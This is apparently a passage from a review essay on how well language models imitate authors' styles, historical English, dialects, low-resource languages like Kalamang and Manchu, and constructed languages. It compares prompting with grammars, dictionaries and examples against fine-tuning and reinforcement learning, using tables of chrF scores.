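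Models have probably been trained on a lot of famous authors' work, but examples in a prompt may still not elicit a style that satisfies expert readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, from instructions and examples. Graduates of creative writing programmes did the same task. They also judged pairs of results without knowing who had written them, though never their own excerpts. They strongly preferred the human imitations for style, with an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 would mean no preference. General readers had no clear preference.

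After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the expert readers preferred its style to that of the human imitators. GPT-4o could therefore write convincingly in these styles, but examples in the prompt had not been enough to make it do so. It is unclear how much of each style the model had already learned, because fine-tuning can teach a style as well as elicit it.

Newer models recognise many styles. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text with no examples or list of candidates and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had said it knew well, 20% of those by authors it called moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it didn't know. Recognising a style is easier than writing in it, and the study didn't test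 imitation. But asking a model how well it knows a variety might be an easy way to predict whether it has knowledge that examples in the prompt could draw on.

### Imitating a period

The English of an earlier period resembles a dialect in that it shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the modern standard but differs in many small preferences. Unlike most dialects, it is well documented in print.

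Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, stated the year and asked it to continue in the same style. They used another model, which they had trained to estimate when a text was published, to date the continuations. They then compared the distribution of estimated dates with the distribution for real passages from the period, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

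| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 passage in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 passages in the prompt | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |

Putting twenty passages in the prompt worked no better than putting in one. The dating model classified most of GPT-4o's continuations as twenty-first-century prose. In one about photography, GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images". Fine-tuning was much less effective at fooling people than at fooling the dating model, which uses only broad features of style. In a separate test, expert readers saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the real one from the period. They chose the authentic passage 56% of the time, the answer from a fine-tuned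 GPT-4o-mini 30% of the time and the answer from the ordinary GPT-4o 10% of the time.

A larger test from September 2026 shows how quickly such results can become outdated. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The prompts describe the context, such as the book's title and year and its author's profession, but include no example passages. For some questions, the model has to write a short passage or a line of dialogue that fits the context. The table shows, out of 100, how well the style of the answers matches the target date and how well the written passages suit their context. The researchers set the second scale so that authentic passages average 90.

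| Model | Match to the target date | Quality of written passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 71.4 |

GPT-6 Astra matches the style of a given date almost perfectly from a description alone, so the 2025 failure reflects the limits of GPT-4o more than the limits of prompting. The context in the prompt also matters. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

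But even the best models still exaggerate, despite having plenty of relevant training data. They fill dialogue for nineteenth-century novels with "thee" and "thou" where the words don't belong, and they make female characters too pious. This is the same kind of error as putting habitual "be" in every sentence of a story. When reasoning models were shown their own poor answers next to the authentic passage, they picked the authentic one between 71% and 84% of the time, so a prompt that asked for a draft and then a revision might improve the result. *Chronologic* did not test this, or whether example passages would reduce the exaggeration.

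### When examples elicit and when they have to teach

A few examples work best when the model can almost write the variety without them. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) first tried the plain request "Write a sentence in Bavarian dialect". GPT-4o-mini's output had typical Bavarian features, such as the article *da* before a person's name and *gw-* where standard German has *gew-*. The model had evidently learned some Bavarian already, so examples would only need to steer it. Gemma 2 produced what the researchers call "pseudo-Bavarian", so examples would have to replace its wrong patterns with right ones.

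Even fairly recent models seem to have trouble learning grammar from examples in the prompt. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 about the grammar of languages they did not know, sometimes with sample sentences and translations. On questions where the language departs from the most common pattern among the world's languages, Gemma 4 answered 41% correctly when given only the language's name and 37% when given 16 sentence pairs. Qwen3.6 fell from 47% to 36%. With more pairs, neither model scored clearly higher than it had with the name alone. The examples apparently pushed the models towards the usual answer instead of the unusual one. Answering questions about grammar isn't the same as writing, but the result is relevant to dialects because their distinctive features also depart from the usual pattern.

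One can tell eliciting from teaching by looking at correct forms that were not in the prompt. A model that writes *Schimmes* without having seen it in the prompt must have learned the word in training. If it writes *rischtisch* after seeing *wischtisch*, it may have inferred the form from the prompt, or it may have known it already. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by scoring regular and arbitrary forms separately, with and without examples. An improvement in regular forms alone would suggest learning from the prompt, while an improvement in arbitrary forms would point to knowledge from training.

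The Mainz study reports only one score for each task, so it doesn't allow this comparison. Its results do suggest that Llama 3.3 had learned few Mainz words. If it had learned many but rarely produced them without examples, a few examples should have raised production by far more than four words in 1,851.

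## What a grammar or dictionary in the prompt can teach

A dictionary and a grammar book contain far more of a variety's words and rules than a few examples do, and a model that could apply everything in them would need little other text. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this idea with *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark for Kalamang, a Papuan language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia. Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, so models can have learned very little of it in pretraining. The researchers gave models material from a linguist's 500-page grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English.

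The models managed some of the translations, and *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) extended the benchmark to 15 more languages. But it was unclear whether the models had learned from the grammar book's explanations, because the book also includes more than 1,000 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and a model could have used only those.

### How chrF scores a translation

Most of the evidence on this question comes as chrF scores. chrF compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the character sequences they share, from single letters up to sequences of six, ignoring spaces. Precision (P) is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. Both are averages over the six lengths, and the final score gives recall more weight:

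chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the dogs" and a model writes "the dog". Every sequence in "thedog" also occurs in "thedogs", so P is 1. The reference has seven single letters, of which the translation has six. It has six pairs of letters, of which the translation has five, and so on:

R = (6/7 + 5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 6 ≈ 0.735

chrF = 100 × 5 × 0.735 / (4 + 0.735) ≈ 78

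The missing plural lowers the score by only 22 points. "The cat" would still score 17, because it shares "the" with the reference. A good translation can also score low if it uses different words. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, cite "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", which scored 24 against the reference "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". chrF is therefore more useful for comparing prompts on the same sentences than for judging whether a translation is good.

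chrF++ also counts single words and pairs of words, which makes it more sensitive to word order. Some papers report either score as a fraction, so that 0.27 means 27. All scores below are out of 100.

### Explanations or example sentences

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the Kalamang grammar's translated example sentences, words and phrases from its explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that could process the whole book at once, and tested the model on 100 sentences. The table shows chrF++ scores.

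| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences, tidied and with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

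The example sentences alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but tidying the sentences and adding word-by-word notes reduced the gap to 0.7. The book's explanations alone beat an empty prompt, but they also mention many Kalamang words, and a word list about a ninth as long did better.

To test whether vocabulary could explain all of this, Aycock and colleagues measured how many of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt, then fitted a straight line predicting the score from this coverage. Every prompt, including the whole book, fell within the line's 95% confidence interval, while prompt length did not predict the score. The explanations apparently helped only because they contained more of the test words. However, with a modest number of prompts and 100 test sentences,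 the fit can't rule out a small contribution from grammar.

Fine-tuning NLLB-1.3B, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences took only an hour on one graphics processor. The model then scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but it did worse than Gemini into English, scoring 28.6.

Grammar books were no more useful for Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some extent. Its score for English to Guarani fell from 26.6 with no material to 22.2 with a whole grammar book and 19.3 with only the book's explanations. Adding a grammar to the prompt may therefore make the output worse when the model can already partly translate the variety.

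Aycock and colleagues did find two tasks on which grammatical information helped. In the first, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with the words in a different order. The best prompt combined example sentences with a list of the language's typological features, which are broad facts such as whether the object comes before the verb. It beat the example sentences alone by up to three percentage points. The second task was to label each part of a word. In *sor=at*, for example, *sor* means "fish" and *=at* marks it as the object. Adding the list raised accuracy from 45.4% to 46.1%, which means little on 97 sentences. In both tasks the help came from this short summary of the grammar, not from the grammar book's own explanations.

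### A ranking from Manchu

The Manchu study by Pei and colleagues gives a clearer ranking. Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty and is now critically endangered, but it has good dictionaries and grammars. The researchers had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences into English and added one kind of material at a time. The last column is a program's rating, also out of 100, of how close each translation is in meaning to the reference.

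| Material in the prompt, added step by step | chrF | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Words split into stems and suffixes | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| + dictionary entries for the words | 31.8 | 58.9 |
| + dictionary entries for the suffixes | 32.9 | 59.8 |
| + common phrases from the dictionary | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| + ten similar sentences with translations | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| + relevant grammar excerpts with examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |
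| + instruction to analyse words and syntax first | 33.4 | 59.0 |

The dictionary accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding sentences similar to the one being translated raised chrF by one point, while adding ten randomly chosen sentences raised it by 0.2. Grammar excerpts added almost nothing, and asking GPT-4o to analyse the sentence before translating it made the result slightly worse because the analyses contained mistakes.

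The order of the steps favours the dictionary, since sentences and grammar could only add what it had not already supplied. The dictionary also contained some grammar, because Manchu expresses much of its grammar through suffixes and some entries explained them. Those entries added 1.1 points of chrF, as much as the similar sentences did. A better conclusion is that GPT-4o could use grammar given as a short note on a particular part of a word, but made little use of longer descriptions.

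GPT-4o might also have known some Manchu already. To check, the researchers replaced every vowel with the next vowel and every consonant with the next consonant, in both the sentences and the material, so that *amban* became *encep*. The scores fell only slightly for most of the six models they tested, so most of the translation ability came from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's scores fell the most. It was trained on a lot of Chinese data and may have learned more Manchu from it.

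### Rules that models can apply

A test that isolates grammar gives a more favourable result. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made new languages by enciphering French and Latin, replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters. Every test item had its own cipher. This made the words unrecognisable but preserved the grammar, so enciphered French forms its plurals the same way French does, with different letters. For some of the French items, the researchers also reversed the letter order, which turned suffixes into prefixes.

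GPT-4o-mini then translated short phrases and sentences from English. Its prompt always contained dictionary entries for the words. Some prompts added excerpts from a grammar book, and others added only the translated examples from those excerpts, without the explanations. The table shows the percentage of translations that matched the reference exactly, with step-by-step reasoning in every condition.

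| What the model had to get right | Dictionary only | + examples | + full excerpts | + full excerpts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun plurals | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb forms and noun plurals together | 0 | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Noun plurals and past participle agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
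| Latin verbs with subject and object | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 types | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The explanations taught GPT-4o-mini how to form plurals, since the examples alone were far less useful. But its accuracy fell from 31% to 3% when it had to combine steps. The dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine singular, so a feminine plural required two changes instead of one.

These results are compatible with the Kalamang ones because the two studies measured different things. A translation with one wrong ending scores 0 on exact match but can still have a high chrF, so a model could learn a good deal of grammar without its chrF rising much. Marmonier and colleagues also supplied only the excerpts that each item needed, whereas Gemini had to find the relevant passages in a whole book.

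The last column shows results for GPT-4o-mini after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked solutions in enciphered French. Each solution used a new cipher, so memorising words couldn't help. The fine-tuned model became very good at applying French rules, but its accuracy on translation into enciphered Latin stayed near zero. Fine-tuning also lowered its average accuracy on translation from enciphered Latin into English, from 10.25% to 1.33%. The model had apparently learned to apply French rules rather than to learn from grammars in general.

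In *Read it in Two Steps*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested finding a grammar rule separately from applying it. They took 109 rules from two textbooks of Zhuang, a language of China, and paired each with sentences that require it. One rule puts adjectives after nouns, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". When Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, received all 109 rules at once, it identified the right one for 53% of the Zhuang sentences. When it considered one rule at a time, it identified the right one for 89%, but also selected about three unnecessary rules per sentence.

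The next table shows Qwen's chrF++ scores when the researchers supplied the right rule. Every prompt also contained the meanings of the words.

| Material in addition to word meanings | Zhuang to Chinese | Chinese to Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| A random rule | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| The right rule, as text | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| The right rule, as code | 61.1 | 86.7 |
| Two sentences that use the rule, without the rule | 61.3 | 80.1 |
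| The right rule as code, and two sentences | 71.4 | 91.6 |

For the code version, GPT-4o rewrote each rule as a short program. A choice between two prefixes, for instance, became an if-else statement. The programs helped most with rules that involve several operations. But each program began with a comment listing the translation steps, so some of the gain may come from the clearer instructions rather than the code.

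In translation from Zhuang to Chinese, example sentences helped about as much as the best version of the rule, and rules and examples together helped more than either alone. This is good evidence that models can make at least some use of grammatical explanations, though the conditions were favourable because most sentences required only one rule. Kalamang sentences usually need several, and there the right rule improved translation into English by 4.6 points when written as text and by 6.1 when written as code.

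*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on artificial formal grammars, in which each rule for building a phrase is paired with one for building its translation. Current models could translate from these rules without example sentences. Differences in word order caused little trouble compared with large grammars, long sentences and unfamiliar scripts.

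In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models an analysis of each sentence, which GPT-4o had to work out for itself in the Manchu study. They used sentences from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal, that linguists had already annotated. A program turned the annotations into instructions that led the model through the sentence one phrase at a time and mentioned each grammar rule where it applied. When these instructions replaced a plain list of the same rules, chrF on Chintang rose from 20.8 to 31.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 31.6 to 36.5 for Gemma 4 31B. On Xibe, both models gained between one and two points.

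Unlike the plain list, the instructions also showed which words belong together. Part of the improvement therefore came from extra information about the sentence, and few minority languages have such annotations. Training models to write the analyses themselves worked less well. After fine-tuning on these analyses, Qwen3-8B scored 25.1 on Chintang. It reproduced the format but often analysed the sentence wrongly.

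### Rewarding a model for using the material

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce particular answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) argued that a model should instead learn the general skill of translating any language from the material in the prompt. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a score determines which become more probable.

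The training data contained about 23,600 sentence pairs. Some paired one of four varieties of Romansh, a Romance language of Switzerland, with German, and the rest paired one of seven other languages with English. Each prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before translating, a short description of the language, two dictionary entries for every word, a few similar sentences with translations and, where available, two grammar passages. Most of the languages lacked a suitable dictionary, so the researchers used a language model to write their entries from the sentences and grammar books.

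In the reinforcement-learning version, the model wrote several answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer was the chrF of its final translation, whatever reasoning came before it. The algorithm then compared each reward with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training makes the third answer more probable and the first less probable. The fine-tuned version was trained on the same prompts, but to reproduce the reference translations.

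The researchers tested both versions on the four Romansh varieties from training, two other Romansh varieties, and five languages absent from the training data: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The table shows chrF scores for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. The scores for the five languages are for translation from English.

| Test | Material in the prompt | Untrained base | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
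|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Romansh varieties seen in training | Yes | 34 | 60 | 52 |
| | No | 22 | 46 | 30 |
| Two other Romansh varieties | Yes | 32 | 55 | 48 |
| | No | 24 | 42 | 37 |
| Five unseen languages | Yes | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| | No | 13 | 14 | 12 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average on the unseen languages from 18 to 27 and beat both alternatives on all five. It gave no advantage without the reference material in the prompt, so the model had not simply become better at guessing. The pattern was the same for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which scored 14 as a base model, 9 after fine-tuning and 24 after reinforcement learning.

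A Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" shows the difference. With the material in the prompt, the reinforcement-learning model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". The fine-tuned model wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands".

The fine-tuned model's average of 9 is hard to interpret. It scored 29 on Kalamang, slightly above the base model's 26, but only between 1 and 6 on the other four languages. On three of those four, it did much better without the material. If it had simply ignored the material, it would have scored about the same with and without it. Even text in the wrong language usually shares enough letters with the reference to score more than 1, so some of the model's answers may have been empty or unusable. The nine-point gain over the base model is therefore better evidence for reinforcement learning than the 18-point lead over fine-tuning.

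Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested versions of the reinforcement-learning model without one kind of material:

| Material in training and testing | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English | Two Romansh varieties seen in training | Two other Romansh varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.6 | 38.4 | 53.2 | 47.9 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 47.7 |
| No example sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 | 52.2 | 46.7 |
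| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.8 |
| Nothing | 17.0 | 19.7 | 41.5 | 37.7 |

The model learned to use dictionaries and example sentences, but removing the grammar passages lowered its score by at most 1.5 points. This may be partly because the reward, chrF, penalizes a wrong word ending only slightly, which leaves little incentive to learn endings from a grammar. The passages may also have been the wrong ones, because the program chose them by how many characters they shared with the sentence, and a relevant rule about word order may not share any.

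Reinforcement learning doesn't always help. Pei and colleagues also applied it to the models they had fine-tuned to write grammatical analyses of Xibe and Chintang, and the scores hardly changed. Those models had already learned to write flawed analyses in a fixed format, whereas Šnajdr and colleagues set no format for the reasoning. The two studies differ in other ways, so the format may not explain the different results.

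### From unseen languages to dialects

Kalamang is a hard case because a model starts with almost none of its words. The Romansh results show how a dialect that resembles a well-documented variety differs. Fine-tuning on four Romansh varieties raised the score on two others, Sursilvan and Surmiran, from 32 to 55, while reinforcement learning raised it to 48. Neighbouring varieties share much of their vocabulary, so a model can use what it memorises about one to translate another, which it can't do with an unrelated language. For a dialect with well-documented relatives, training on those relatives therefore looks more promising than training a general skill of using reference material. The training data also included sentences in Tuatschin, a dialect of Sursilvan, with English translations, which made the test slightly easier than it appears.

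Which material helps also varies by language. Removing the example sentences lowered the score by about seven points on English to Kalamang but only about one on the Romansh varieties. Removing the dictionary still lowered the Romansh scores by about seven or eight points. A model that has learned a closely related language presumably needs little help with sentence structure but still needs a dictionary for the words that differ.

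This may explain why grammar alone did so little for Tuatschin in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026). Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash rules or whole sections from grammar books and had it translate into English. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin |
|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.3 | 22.3 |
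| Extracted rules in the prompt | 25.3 | 21.5 |
| Grammar sections in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800 sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 |

Grammar sections added 16.5 points for Kalamang but only 1.2 for Tuatschin, and the extracted rules made Tuatschin slightly worse. (The paper's text describes prompting as worse than no material for Tuatschin, but its table shows this small gain for sections.) Gemini could already understand some Tuatschin, probably from related Romansh text in its training data. A small amount of fine-tuning helped more than prompting for Tuatschin, but prompting was far better for Kalamang. The test sentences came from the same grammar books as the sections, so much of the Kalamang gain may again come from shared vocabulary.

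All of these Romansh tests measure translation out of the minority variety. A model that translates Tuatschin into English must recognise its words and endings but need not produce them, so the results reveal little about how well it can write in a dialect. The Mainz study suggests that writing is harder, since rules extracted from a dictionary helped Llama 3.3 define dialect words but not produce them. A model that writes from grammar rules may also exaggerate the dialect, as Trans-EnV did.

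None of these studies of real languages gave a grammar or dictionary to a 2026 frontier model either. Ravikumar and colleagues came closest by testing GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, but they ran it without any material. It scored 12.0 on Kalamang and 19.6 on Tuatschin, no better overall than GPT-4.1, which scored 11.3 and 22.6. Newer models may be much better at finding and applying the right rule in a long book, which was the main difficulty for Qwen-2.5 in 2025, but scores obtained without the book can't show whether they are.

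## Constructed languages and invented slang as controlled tests

Researchers can rarely be sure of all the rules of a natural dialect or how much of it was in a model's training data. Constructed languages reduce both problems. Their designers publish a grammar and a word list, so testers can check whether a form is correct, and most have so few texts that researchers can collect and count a large share of them. Some constructed languages closely resemble natural ones and others resemble none, which helps researchers separate what a model has learned about a language from what it carries over from similar languages.

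Constructed languages generally have no native speakers, so a tester can check a sentence against the rules but may find nobody who can say whether it sounds natural.

### Twenty-one languages and twelve models

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest test, covering 21 constructed languages. Sixteen, such as Esperanto and Interlingua, are a posteriori, with words taken from natural languages. The other five are a priori, with words made from scratch: Klingon from *Star Trek*, J. R. R. Tolkien's Quenya and Sindarin, Láadan, and Kotava, which is meant for international communication.

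The difference is easy to see in the sentence "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights":

| Language | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Interlingua | Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal in dignitate e in derectos. |
| Kotava | Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf gu bagaliuca is rokeem. |

Someone who has never studied Interlingua can read most of the first version. *Human*, *equal* and *in* are English words, *dignitate* is close to "dignity", *nasce* is Italian for "is born", and *derectos* resembles Spanish *derechos* ("rights"). A model that has learned English, Italian and Spanish has the same advantage.

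The only familiar-looking word in the Kotava version is *is*, but judging by its position, it means "and", as in *nuyaf is miltaf* ("free and equal"). Even with the translation, a reader can guess little more than that *-af* may be an adjective ending. A model must either have learned these words from Kotava text or find them in the prompt.

Jeong and colleagues had twelve models translate up to 1,000 sentences per language in each direction, without step-by-step reasoning. Ten were open-weight models from the OLMo, Qwen and Gemma families, and the other two were the commercial models GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The open-weight models averaged 21.3 chrF++ when translating from English into a posteriori languages and 9.2 into a priori ones. Translating into English, they averaged 35.2 and 14.5, respectively.

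Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that simply returned the English sentence would get some credit in Interlingua, because the two languages share so many letter sequences. The researchers therefore also subtracted the score for copying the source sentence:

| Points above copying | A priori | A posteriori |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, from English | −1.8 | 5.9 |
| Open models, into English | 4.5 | 20.1 |
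| Commercial models, from English | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| Commercial models, into English | 31.1 | 33.8 |

When translating English into a priori languages, the open models did worse on average than if they had left the English unchanged. The commercial models did much better, and they translated into English about as well from a priori languages as from constructed languages whose words came from natural ones. They had evidently learned a good deal of vocabulary from the a priori languages.

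These averages count every language equally, although some test sets are tiny. Dutton World Speedwords has only 79 sentence pairs, about eight of them for testing. But individual translations show the same pattern. Both commercial models correctly translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon as *laDtaH be'*, while the smallest OLMo model wrote *nuqneH*, a well-known Klingon greeting. The largest Gemma model correctly translated "This country is small" into Interlingua as *Iste pais es parve*. A smaller one wrote the Latin *Haec patria est parva*, and the smallest wrote something close to Italian. Models that had learned too little about a national variety of English made a similar mistake by using the rules of British English.

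An a posteriori origin helps only if the words are still recognisable. Volapük, a nineteenth-century international language, took the two halves of its name from "world" and "speak", but few readers would guess that. The models scored much lower on it than on most other a posteriori languages designed for international use.

### Exposure and word lists

Jeong and colleagues estimated how much of each language was in OLMo 2's searchable pretraining corpus. They took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences per language from their collection and counted how often these occurred in the corpus. For a posteriori languages, OLMo 2 scored higher where the corpus contained more of the language, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions. For a priori languages, the scores stayed about the same however often the sequences appeared.

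Exposure could still help with a priori languages, since there are only five of them and OLMo 2 translated them so badly that its scores had little room to vary. Perhaps none of them had enough text in the corpus to make a difference. Even a little Interlingua text may help a model, because it mostly has to learn which of several familiar-looking forms the language uses, whereas a few Kotava sentences leave most of the vocabulary unknown.

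A word list should therefore help more with a priori languages than with a posteriori ones, and it did. For each word in a sentence, the prompt included the dictionary entry with the closest spelling. These entries raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for translation into English by an average of 9.8 points for a priori languages and 5.1 for a posteriori ones. OLMo 2 gained 8.2 and 6.2 points, respectively. The smaller gain for a posteriori languages suggests that the models could already guess many of those words.

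### When writing is easier than reading

Models usually translate out of a constructed language better than into it. Toki Pona, which has only about 130 words, was an exception for the two commercial models. They averaged 52.1 when translating into it and 34.5 when translating it into English.

The sentence "My hovercraft is full of eels" shows why. Toki Pona has no word for "hovercraft" or "eel", so the reference translation uses *tomo tawa telo* ("water-moving house") and *kala linja* ("rope fish"). A writer can find these combinations with some ingenuity, but a reader who starts from "water-moving house" can't know that the original said "hovercraft" and would more naturally choose "boat".

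The score probably exaggerates the difference. Two Toki Pona sentences on the same subject are likely to share words because the language has so few, whereas two good English translations may share hardly any. The reversal also depends on the model knowing the language. Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.3 when writing Toki Pona and 23.2 when reading it, but after training on Toki Pona text it scored 59.6 and 41.1.

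### How quickly a model learns an unfamiliar vocabulary

Eight of the languages had more than 20,000 sentence pairs, enough for a training experiment. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B on each and tested it at intervals. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English, by the number of tokens the model had trained on.

| Language | Untrained | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
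|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua (a posteriori) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto (a posteriori) | 49.5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.3 |
| Ido (a posteriori) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Lingua Franca Nova (a posteriori) | 30.3 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 64.2 |
| Toki Pona (a posteriori) | 13.3 | 26.8 | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Lojban (a posteriori) | 9.0 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 43.5 |
| Quenya (a priori) | 8.6 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 68.3 |
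| Klingon (a priori) | 7.9 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 56.5 |

Performance on the two a priori languages stayed low for roughly the first 16,000 tokens and then rose substantially. Kotava, which the researchers added as a check, showed the same pattern until its smaller supply of text ran out, so the slow start is not limited to languages from fiction.

Lojban is the most informative case. It is an a posteriori language because its designers blended words from several natural languages, but the resulting words don't look like their sources. Its curve resembles Klingon's rather than Esperanto's, so a model's performance seems to depend on whether it can recognise the words, regardless of their origin.

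The published graph makes the late climb look more sudden than it was, because each step along its axis doubles the training. Quenya gained 2.7 points over the first 16,384 tokens, 7.7 over the next 16,384 and 9.3 over the 32,768 after that. It therefore improved fastest per token quite early, in the second stretch. Klingon started more slowly but still improved, gaining 1.0, 1.4 and 4.0 points over the same stretches.

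Still, a slow start matters when there is little text. Klingon's training set, about 39,000 sentence pairs used in both directions, has roughly a million tokens, so 16,384 tokens are only about 600 pairs. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of Kalamang also achieved little. A team that stopped there might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't learn the language.

The final scores call for more caution because the test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, which for Quenya and Klingon included translations of the video game *Minecraft*. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but stock phrases could still have raised the scores. The model did learn vocabulary, though. As training went on, its internal activations for words in the eight languages became more similar to those for their English meanings.

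### Pig Latin and simple ciphers

A researcher can also make a new variety by applying a mechanical rule to an existing language. Pig Latin, a children's game, moves the consonants at the start of each English word to the end and adds *-ay*, so "should" becomes *ouldshay*. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes *Ipx bsf zpv?* Someone who understands the rule can apply it equally well with a shift of two or twelve.

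*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The test covered all 25 possible shifts. Web text mostly uses three of them: one, the simplest; three, which Julius Caesar used; and thirteen, which online forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. It got 82% right with a shift of one and 76% with three, but only 2% with two.

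GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. When given the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted by twelve places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It kept the general shape of the sentence and filled in plausible words.

The same thing happened with Pig Latin. The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which is identical except that it adds *-uv* instead of *-ay*. GPT-4 converted 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin and 13% into Boar Etruscan. The researchers also compared real variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. In a large web corpus, they found 68 mentions of the variant that adds *-way*, 46 of *-ay*, 26 of *-yay* and 8 of *-hay*. GPT-4's accuracy rose with these counts, from 23% to 42%.

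When GPT-4 translated these variants back into English, the choice of ending made no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. That may also partly explain why models understand dialects better than they write them.

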